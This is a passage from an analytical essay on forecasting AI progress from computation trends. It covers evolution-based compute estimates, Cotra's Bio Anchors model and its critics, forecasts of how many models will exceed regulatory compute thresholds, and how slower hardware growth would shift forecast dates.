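The slowdown also makes the forecast date more sensitive to the assumed requirement. Available computation reaches a target 2.8 OOM away in 2030, but takes almost six more years to reach one that is a single OOM further. With fast growth throughout, that extra OOM would take 17 months. Two forecasters who disagree by a factor of ten about the requirement might therefore barely disagree about the date, as long as both expect the requirement to be met before spending levels off.

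### Late tails and ceilings

Lowering the assumed growth rate delays the forecast date by more than raising it by the same amount brings the date forward. If growth is equally likely to be 0.10, 0.17 or 0.24 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the wait for six OOM is 60, 35 or 25 years. The average wait is 40 years, five years longer than the wait at the average rate.

The effect is stronger over a realistic range. With the inputs used earlier for AI chips, Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a central estimate of 40 years to gain six OOM. The upper edge of the 95% range reaches six OOM after 26 years and the lower edge after 78. Within that range, six OOM could therefore arrive up to 38 years later than the central estimate but only up to 14 years earlier, even though the formula treats faster and slower chip progress than expected symmetrically.

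With a hard limit on chip efficiency, better chips alone could never close some gaps. Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit for conventional chips would cap the gain over an H100 in operations per dollar at about 2,200-fold, or 3.3 OOM. At a fixed budget and electricity price, chips improving from the H100's level by 0.17 OOM a year could close a gap of 3.2 OOM in 19 years, but they could never close one of 3.4 OOM. Faster growth would only mean reaching the limit sooner. To close a six-OOM gap, the buyer would have to spend about 450 times as much, however quickly chips improved.

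If there is any chance that available computation will level off before the gap closes, the average wait is infinite. A forecaster can still give the probability of closing the gap by a given year, and a median date if that probability eventually passes one half.

### Running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, considered a gap much larger than six OOM. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued, in different forms, that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did, and the paper examined this argument. In one version, engineers would run evolution again on a computer. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, tests each one and makes varied copies of the best ones. On a fast enough machine, it might search through possible minds as thoroughly as natural selection did.

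Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast the machine would have to be:

1. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Engineers could skip the earlier evolution of cells, since computers run on electricity.
2. Testing the candidates is usually the most expensive part of a genetic algorithm, and testing for intelligence plausibly means simulating a brain. The cost therefore depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of animals. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10²⁴, and a further factor of ten for all other animals gives 10²⁵.
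3. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s to run in real time, and a model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Still more detail would add three or four OOM. Treating groups of neurons together could save two or three OOM compared with the simple model. The range is therefore roughly 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.
4. Fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running 10⁹ times faster than real time.

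The paper's estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range matches the inputs (10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹), but the inputs for the bottom (10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10⁹) give 10³⁴, a thousand times the paper's figure.

The fastest supercomputer in the comparison, Japan's K computer, ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the gap was 15 to 28 orders of magnitude. Ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, closing the gap would take 100 to 188 years, giving a date between 2112 and 2200. Starting the range at 10³⁴ FLOP/s instead of 10³¹ delays the early date by roughly 20 years, to about 2133.

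Shulman and Bostrom concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not be enough. At their rate, a century gives 15 orders of magnitude (OOM), which just reaches the lower figure they printed but falls well short of the corrected one. They thought more machines, specialised hardware or a longer run could add only a few OOM.

Their rate of 0.15 OOM (41%) a year has held up well. It matches Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure for 16-bit performance per dollar. In the table, only the growth rate changes, and the starting point stays at 2012.

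| Growth rate | OOM a year | 15-OOM gap | 18-OOM gap | 28-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers, used in 2012 | 0.15 | 100 years | 121 years | 188 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 0.17 | 88 years | 106 years | 165 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 0.40 | 38 years | 45 years | 70 years |
| Training compute, since 2020 | 0.70 | 21 years | 26 years | 40 years |

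The last row can't be a forecast. If the cost of a run kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million in 2025, a single run would cost as much as the world produces in a year by about 2035. By then, training compute would have grown by only about 7 OOM, less than half the smallest gap. The 0.40 rate has the same weakness, because it requires spending on chips to rise about 1.7-fold every year for four decades or more.

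Higher spending has already closed part of the gap. The Colossus 2 data centre runs at about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 5 orders of magnitude above the K computer 14 years earlier, whereas the 2012 rate would have given 2 orders of magnitude. The comparison overstates the gain, because supercomputer ratings normally use 64-bit numbers. The corrected low estimate of 10³⁴ is still 12.8 orders of magnitude above Colossus 2, which would take 75 years to close at 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

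Energy limits would probably stop the search before then. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that conventional chips could perform at most about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, a machine running at 10³¹ FLOP/s would draw 3.4 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a fifth of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. One running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s would need 200 times the Earth's sunlight. Spreading the work over a century would reduce that to twice the Earth's sunlight, so no plausible growth rate makes this search feasible on conventional chips if it has to simulate as many neurons as evolution used.

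### How much could a better search save?

Engineers probably wouldn't have to simulate that many. Natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence, and often works against it, since a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of natural selection acts on unrelated contests, such as the one between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and give the candidates a series of gradually harder tests.

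Shulman and Bostrom expected this to save many OOM but found no good way to estimate how many. They wrote that the saving could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The table gives the wait from 2012 for each saving, at their own growth rate.

| Saving from better search | 15-OOM gap | 18-OOM gap | 28-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 121 years | 188 years |
| 5 OOM | 67 years | 87 years | 154 years |
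| 10 OOM | 34 years | 54 years | 121 years |
| 25 OOM | No wait | No wait | 20 years |

With an 18-OOM gap, saving 10 OOM brings the date forward as much as growth 2.25 times as fast would. Saving 25 OOM instead of 5 moves the date by up to 134 years. A better hardware forecast would therefore do little to settle when this kind of search becomes possible. Whether energy is an obstacle also depends on the saving. Cutting 10 OOM from the corrected low estimate would reduce the required speed to 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which chips at the efficiency limit could reach on about 3.4 gigawatts.

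The requirement also rises because the estimate covers only brains, while animals evolved in bodies and in a physical world, and a genetic algorithm needs an environment in which to test its candidates. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, and that it could take far less computation than simulating each brain for a whole lifetime. Robots could be tested in the real world instead, but the tests would have to run in real time, so the search might take millions of years.

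Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. Suppose it evolves on only one in a thousand planets that have life. All intelligent observers will still live on planets where it did, so the fact that humans evolved does not show that evolution usually produces intelligence. A programmer might have to simulate a thousand planets to get one success, which would add three OOM, or 20 years at the 2012 rate. Shulman and Bostrom considered odds as extreme as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make the search infeasible at any growth rate.

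How seriously to take this depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers like us exist, so it strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. The self-sampling assumption instead treats each observer as a random draw from those that exist, and does not by itself count our existence as evidence for that view.

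Under the second rule, researchers can still learn from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans, a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently, which is evidence that those steps weren't extraordinarily unlikely. This evidence doesn't cover anything the common ancestor already had, such as neurons, or the steps from an octopus's abilities to a human's.

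### Cotra's estimate of the same search

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) made a similar estimate for the most demanding of the six hypotheses in its forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the whole forecast in the same way, dividing the gap in computation by the growth rate of computation.

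Cotra counted total operations instead of the speed needed to finish in a year. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor over that time was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system she put at 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any moment, the total is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

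Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give almost the same answer as Cotra's at the low end. A machine running at 10³⁴ FLOP/s for a year performs 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. The match is partly luck, because Shulman and Bostrom counted mostly insects and allowed about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, while Cotra counted worms and allowed about 1 FLOP/s per connection between neurons. With the 10³¹ FLOP/s printed in Shulman and Bostrom's paper, the total would be 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

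The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP by Cotra's estimate, 18 orders of magnitude (OOM) below the evolution figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP. Grok 4 narrowed the gap to 14.3 OOM in 2025. Closing the rest would take 84 years at 0.17 OOM a year or 20 years at 0.70. If growth falls from the faster rate to the slower one in 2030, the largest run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP around 2095.

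Cotra thought evolution's total was more likely to overestimate than underestimate the computation training would need. Natural populations are probably much larger than an efficient search would use, and survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. AI systems had also learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. By her count, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution, while Grok 4's used as much as about 50 seconds. She gave about a 10% probability that developers using 2020 methods would need even more computation than this hypothesis allows, and thought 25% would also be defensible.

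She had not studied the inputs closely, and noted that she might have left out relevant computation, such as the evolution of cells before neurons. She was also uncertain how much less than the full total might be enough, so she used a distribution with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude (OOM). At a growth rate of 0.17 OOM a year, one standard deviation corresponds to about 29 years of growth.

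Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment, which could change it by many orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to quantify this omission during a two-month mentorship project, but after about twenty hours had found no reliable way to do it. They instead collected other people's criticisms and added their own estimate, based on the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. The last column below converts these figures into dates at a growth rate of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

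| How the estimate is made | FLOP | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Solar energy, converted at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 years earlier |
| Cotra's count of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | – |
| Solar energy, converted at Landauer's limit | 10⁴⁵ | 24 years later |
| Cotra's count, allowing for Earth's luck | Up to 10⁴⁷ | Up to 35 years later |
| Simulating every molecule on Earth | 10⁶⁰ | 112 years later |

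Several of these estimates are upper bounds rather than best guesses. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, for example, starts from the most computation the Earth could support given the energy it can radiate, then cuts that by many OOM. The molecular simulation is also a poor estimate of what a search needs, since evolving a mind surely doesn't require tracking every molecule in the sea. Without that row, the estimates span about 7 OOM, or 39 years. The wait for Cotra's own figure varies even more, from 65 to 108 years, across Epoch AI's interval for chip progress.

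### Laws that name a number of operations

Some laws apply to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers know the amount of computation and need to forecast how many models will exceed it, which is the reverse of the usual question.

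Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made such a forecast to 2028. They assumed that the computation used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and the 6.3-fold growth they found in past training compute, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Running the model a thousand times with varied inputs gave these medians:

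| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All released so far above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| All released so far above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| All released so far above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| All released so far above 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0–8 |
| New that year, within one OOM of the largest model | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

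The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising, while the number close to the largest model stays flat. A simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model explains why. In their data, models ten times as large received about ten times as much computation in total. If that holds exactly, the number of models released in a year within *d* OOM of the largest is

2.3 × *d* / *s*,

where *s* is the largest model's share of that year's training compute and 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Total computation cancels out, because when it doubles, the models double in size too. Kumar and Manning assumed that *s* lies mostly between 5% and 50%. Taking 16%, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives about 14 models within one OOM of the largest, 7 within half an OOM and 22 within one and a half. Their full model gives medians of 14–16, 6–8 and 20–24.

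With a fixed threshold, *d* grows every year as the largest model moves further above the threshold. At 4.1-fold growth, or 0.61 OOM a year, the formula gives about nine more new models each year than the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. The total therefore grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

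The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP depends much less on the growth rate than the size of the largest model does. Kumar and Manning's model gives 23 such models at the end of 2024, when the largest had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. From that starting point, the simplified formula gives about 100 by the end of 2028 with 2-fold yearly growth and about 175 with 6.3-fold growth. The largest model of 2028 would be almost a hundred times as large with the faster growth, but the count would be less than twice as high. A regulator can therefore plan its staffing from a rough growth forecast, provided the mix of large and small models doesn't change much.

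The division of training compute among models is a larger source of uncertainty. If the largest model takes 8% of training compute instead of 16%, the number of models close to it doubles. Kumar and Manning had only a few years of data on this share, which ranged from 10% to 46% between 2020 and 2024. They tested their forecasting model on 2020–2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count. This is a weak test because they had fitted the model to data from 2017–2023, which includes those years, though they call the result considerable evidence that the forecast intervals will hold.

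The forecast also isn't a count of the models that the law will cover. The underlying database lists only notable models, so it misses some that exceed a threshold, especially smaller ones. It also includes some that will be available only in countries where the rules don't apply. Companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own, which would raise the number of models covered. Regulators can also change the thresholds, as the AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to do.

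A threshold set relative to the largest model would keep the regulator's workload steady, but the regulator would need to know how much computation that model used, which developers often don't publish. The growth rate would also determine how long a model of a given size stayed covered. A model that matches the largest of its day falls more than one OOM behind after 1/*g* years. That is about 17 months if the largest runs grow by 0.70 OOM a year, and almost six years if they grow by 0.17. After that, a new model of the same size would fall below the threshold, even though it would be no less capable than the one the rules used to cover. As Kumar and Manning point out, the choice between the two kinds of threshold depends partly on whether a model's risks come from how much computation it used or from how far ahead of other models it is.

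## How much did the Bio Anchors forecast depend on its computing assumptions?

The evolution estimate was one of six hypotheses in Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors. Together they gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Many forecasters now think that is too late, mainly because Cotra expected algorithms to improve slowly. Her hardware forecast was nearly right for 2025, and it has the most effect on her probabilities for late in the century.

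Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. An economy that now doubles every 25 years would then double every two and a half years.

Her model starts with a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. It then estimates how many FLOP the best-funded project could afford in a given year. The chance of transformative AI by that year is the probability that this amount is enough, after allowing for better algorithms.

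### Six guesses at the requirement

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary from 2022, gives the median and weight of each hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
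| Genome | The brain's speed, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
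| None of these | All six are far too low | – | 10% |

The "horizon" is the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, one of which is the time a model needs to process as much data as a person takes in during a second. For the three brain-sized networks,

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon × number of data points.

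A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, but one learning to run a company might have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, so each data point takes far more computation. Cotra considered the length of this delay, called the horizon, her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anywhere from one subjective second to a billion.

She also assumed that a single training run would produce the transformative model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she thought many interacting projects were more likely to transform the economy, as many inventions did in the Industrial Revolution. She found reasons to treat the single run as an upper bound and reasons to treat it as a lower bound, and used it as a central estimate.

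### What a project could afford

For 2025, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion. After that, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought 10²⁴ FLOP. Spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output, which would grow by 3% a year.

Going from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar takes 21.3 doublings. At 2.5 years each, prices stop falling around 2078. If the American economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020, spending reaches its own limit much sooner, around 2042, at about $400 billion. (A doubling time of 2.5 years for spending would move that to 2047.)

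| Year | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the largest run, in 2020 dollars | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| 2078 | 10²⁴ | $1.2 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| 2100 | 10²⁴ | $2.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10³⁶ FLOP |

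Cotra also expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a maximum that differed between hypotheses. Halving every three years would cut the requirement about a thousandfold between 2020 and 2050, making the 2050 budget equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That exceeds the medians of four hypotheses, which together have 60% of the weight. Each hypothesis is spread over several orders of magnitude, so the budget would not cover all of that 60% but would cover some of the remaining 40%. In the full model, the chance of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

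### Changing the hardware forecast

The blogger Nostalgebraist reran the model with different assumptions about how far hardware prices would fall in total:

| Total gain in FLOP per dollar since 2020 | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860× | 52% |
| About 86,000× | 66% |
| About 8.6 million× (close to Cotra's assumption) | 78% |
| Unlimited | 88% |

At Cotra's rate, 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 implies 10¹⁷ in 2020, so her cap is a ten-million-fold gain over 2020. The 34% in the first row surprised Nostalgebraist, who had expected the forecast to collapse without hardware progress. The chance stays that high because spending still grows from $1 billion to $2.2 trillion and algorithms still improve. Even free computation can't raise the chance to 100%, because Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that all her hypotheses underestimate the computation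 needed.

Each order of magnitude of hardware progress adds six or seven percentage points to the probability that Bio Anchors forecasts. The effect is this small because the estimate of the computation required is spread over about 20 orders of magnitude, so each one contains only around 5% of the probability on average.

Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's law continues. In *Futurist predictions*, a long review of how futurists' predictions turned out, Luu goes further, objecting that one input controls much of the answer and that Cotra, who is not a chip expert, had little evidence for the value she chose. The model turns a guess about hardware into a confident-looking 78%. Luu would trust that figure more if someone had simply guessed it, because the uncertainty would be obvious.

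The criticism is fair for 2100 but much weaker for the median date. A cap on prices has no effect until prices reach it. In 2052, the model's median year, a dollar buys about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so Cotra could have lowered her cap by three OOM without moving that year at all. (If prices levelled off gradually instead of stopping at the cap, there would be some effect earlier.)

Physical limits give some reason to lower Cotra's cap on computation per dollar. At Ho and colleagues' estimated limit for conventional chips, even if the chips were free, a dollar would buy enough electricity for at most about 10²² 16-bit operations. Cotra's cap is a hundred times higher, so reaching it would take cheaper electricity, shorter number formats or a different kind of hardware. With a cap of 10²² FLOP per dollar, the price of computation would stop falling around 2062. By Nostalgebraist's figures, the chance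 of transformative AI would still be 47% by 2050 and would be about 66% by 2100.

Changing how fast prices fall has almost the opposite effect. If they halved every 3.5 years, a dollar would buy a seventh as much computation in 2050 as Cotra assumed, lowering the chance by then by five or six percentage points. But prices would still reach her cap by 2099, so the chance by 2100 would barely change. Changing several inputs at once has a larger effect. With superforecasters' medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, the model's estimate of the chance by 2100 falls to 60%.

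### Single numbers for uncertain quantities

Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, but used a single value for each growth rate. Matthew Barnett pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that the final probabilities therefore don't account for uncertainty about those rates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn made the same objection and called the model overconfident. Cotra had called the growth inputs much more tentative than her work on the requirement, and encouraged readers to substitute their own.

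Farmer and Lafond's error formula suggests how much uncertainty the Bio Anchors forecast leaves out. For AI chips, the formula's 95% range for growth in computation per dollar over twenty years runs from 15-fold to 60,000-fold, a spread of 3.6 orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude changes the probability of transformative AI by the mid-2040s by six or seven percentage points, so the two ends of the range give probabilities about 23 points apart. Spending and algorithms would add further uncertainty.

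Barnett also thought that Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic. In the decade before she wrote, the price of computation had halved only about every 3.5 years. Cotra gave three reasons for expecting 2.5:

1. The recent slow trend was probably the best single guide, and likely reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing.
2. The older, faster trend had lasted much longer and survived more than one change of hardware, so it made little sense to extend a slow decade over the next fifty years.
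3. Nvidia's A100, new in 2020, was much better than the chip it replaced.

Barnett found the second reason weak and the third especially weak. He expected each halving to take three to four years or longer, and thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

So far the evidence favours Cotra. Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures for Nvidia's data-centre chips imply that the price of computation halves every 2 to 2.5 years. Epoch AI found in its 2026 study of AI chip sales that performance per dollar grew 49% a year, which implies a halving every 1.7 years. One of Barnett's commenters had suggested that AI developers could beat the slower trend, which covered computing in general, because they could also gain from specialised chips, better networks and shorter number formats. The commenter expected those gains to last perhaps ten years, so Barnett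 could still be right about the middle of the century.

Barnett concluded that a corrected forecast would be later and more uncertain. The commenter replied that extra uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so it should raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter's point turned out to be more useful, because the model had given less than a 10% chance of a date as early as today's typical forecast, and using a distribution for the rate of algorithmic progress would have raised that chance.

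### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing, as he did against Moravec's, that the computation required depends on methods nobody has discovered yet. Cotra's model represents discovery as a steady fall in the computation required. Yudkowsky expected a less gradual change, like the invention of the aeroplane. An engineer in 1900 could not have built one with any amount of engine power, but many engineers could by 1920.

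He also argued that the date was too late. If existing methods would produce transformative AI only in the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones and would probably succeed. This is a good reason to move the forecast earlier, but it provides no estimate of how much earlier, since the same argument would apply to a forecast of 2080.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against the report was partly historical. He cited "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about thirty years after the time of writing. Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of about 2050, fits this pattern well. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the comparison with earlier biological forecasts did little to undermine the report. He saw the model as one tool for thinking about dates, not a complete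 forecast.

By 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, could compare both positions with six years of progress. He found no change of the kind Yudkowsky had predicted. The largest break was the arrival of reasoning models around 2024, which he considered too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. Progress had come mainly from more computation and gradual improvements to existing methods, as assumed in the model. But Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect an earlier date, even though the reason was deep learning rather than a new method.

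### Inputs and outcomes

Cotra forecast a training budget of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2025, and training Grok 4 that year took about 5 × 10²⁶. Her forecast was about 20% too low, after five years in which training compute grew several thousandfold. It was this close because two larger errors mostly cancelled out. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, half of what she expected, but each dollar bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP, two and a half times her estimate.

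Algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. She had based her assumption mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The computation needed to match the 2012 model had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The time needed to solve a collection of optimisation problems on fixed hardware fell at a similar rate, halving about every 13 months over 21 years.

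Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers had aimed directly at those narrow benchmarks, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that some readers would want to adjust it in the opposite direction.

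A review of a later model exposed the error. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Bio Anchors in which AI systems help with AI research and so speed up their own improvement, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with the AI companies' plans. According to Alexander's account of the review, each year computation for training had grown 3.6-fold and algorithms had improved threefold, so effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year. They had also ignored the growing length of training runs, but were close on spending and hardware prices.

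Alexander attributes the gap in algorithmic progress to the choice of task. Later research found that the measured rate of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching 2012's image recognition performance was easy, and researchers had already made most of the possible reductions in computation.

He compares the 10.7-fold growth with 3.6-fold growth in effective compute under the old assumptions. The 3.6 figure seems too high for Cotra. After 2025 she assumes yearly growth factors of 1.32 for hardware, 1.41 for spending and about 1.3 for algorithms, which multiply to 2.4. Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2020 would add up to Alexander's twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, ten years before her median. The figure fits Davidson's median of 2043 better.

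With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives 2030. Alexander notes that this date matches current opinion. That agreement doesn't confirm the forecast, because transformative AI has not arrived and many current forecasts rely on the same trends.

### Did the hardware forecast matter?

A simplified version of Cotra's model can separate the effects of hardware and algorithms. It replaces her distribution with a single requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training runs of 2020, the gap Alexander gives. It keeps her spending path and her budget for 2025 but leaves out her limits on algorithmic progress. Including those limits would make the dates in the first row later.

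| Algorithmic progress since 2020 | Prices halve every 2.5 years | Prices halve every 3.5 years | Prices stop falling in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× a year, as assumed | 2047 | 2051 | 2068 |
| 3× a year, as measured | 2033 | 2033 | 2035 |

Correcting the assumed rate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward by 14 years. Even keeping the image-recognition trend at 16 months, instead of slowing it down, would have given 2040, the median Cotra adopted in 2022.

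Correcting only the growth in computation would have left the forecast date at 2047. If the computation budget grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025 because of higher spending, spending reaches 1% of output around 2031 instead of 2042, but from 2042 onwards the budget buys the same amount of computation on either path. With the measured rate of algorithmic progress, the same correction moves the date from 2033 to 2031.

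Hardware therefore mattered little in this case because algorithms closed the gap so quickly. An end to progress in chips delays the forecast date by 21 years if algorithms improve slowly, but by less than two if they improve threefold every year. The measured rate of algorithmic improvement is also uncertain, and it may not last. If it fell to 1.3-fold a year in 2030, hardware would matter more, because the date would be 2036 with falling hardware prices and 2041 without them.

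The growth rate also determines how much the choice of hypothesis matters. Alexander says that the differences between the horizons make little difference, and that using only the most plausible hypothesis barely changes the result. Available computation takes two and a half years to grow by the 2.5 orders of magnitude between the short and medium horizons if it grows 10.7-fold a year, but six and a half years at Cotra's 2.4-fold rate, and longer once spending stops rising.

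He also considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds and have not transformed the economy. That seems premature, because Cotra's horizon describes how much data it takes to get useful feedback in training, not how long a task the finished model can do. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median requirement under the lifetime hypothesis, so that hypothesis now looks doubtful, but it is a thousandth of the median for the short horizon.

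In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set early and late limits on when advanced AI will arrive. The late limit depends most on hardware. Karnofsky had written elsewhere that this century would probably bring enough computation even for the most demanding hypotheses. Barnett replied that this follows mainly from assuming fast progress in price-performance. Under Cotra's conservative inputs, the median falls at 2100, and the computing budget is still not very close to what repeating evolution would require.

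With Cotra's cap on FLOP per dollar, the computing budget for 2100 is 2.2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, so algorithms would have to improve about 45,000-fold to reach the evolution hypothesis's 10⁴¹. With a cap of 10²² FLOP per dollar, they would have to improve 4.5 million-fold. This difference has little effect on whether transformative AI could arrive by 2035, but it matters for any claim that transformative AI will almost certainly arrive by 2100.

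## What happens to current AI forecasts if computation grows more slowly?

In the simplified Bio Anchors calculation, an end to progress in chips delayed the forecast by less than two years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. This result assumes researchers would find better algorithms just as quickly with less computation. If their experiments need increasing amounts of computation, a hardware slowdown also slows progress in algorithms, and the delay is much longer. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers need this extra computation, which is the main reason their delays are so long.

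### From computation to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. Their first equation makes the horizon *Y* depend on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

The second equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of research and gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

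d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here *E* is experimental compute, which researchers use for trial runs of new ideas. A higher λ means extra experiments bring more progress, and a higher β means each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. If the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, algorithmic progress speeds up until the two grow equally fast. If the top grows more slowly, progress slows down until they match. In the long run, therefore,

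growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*.

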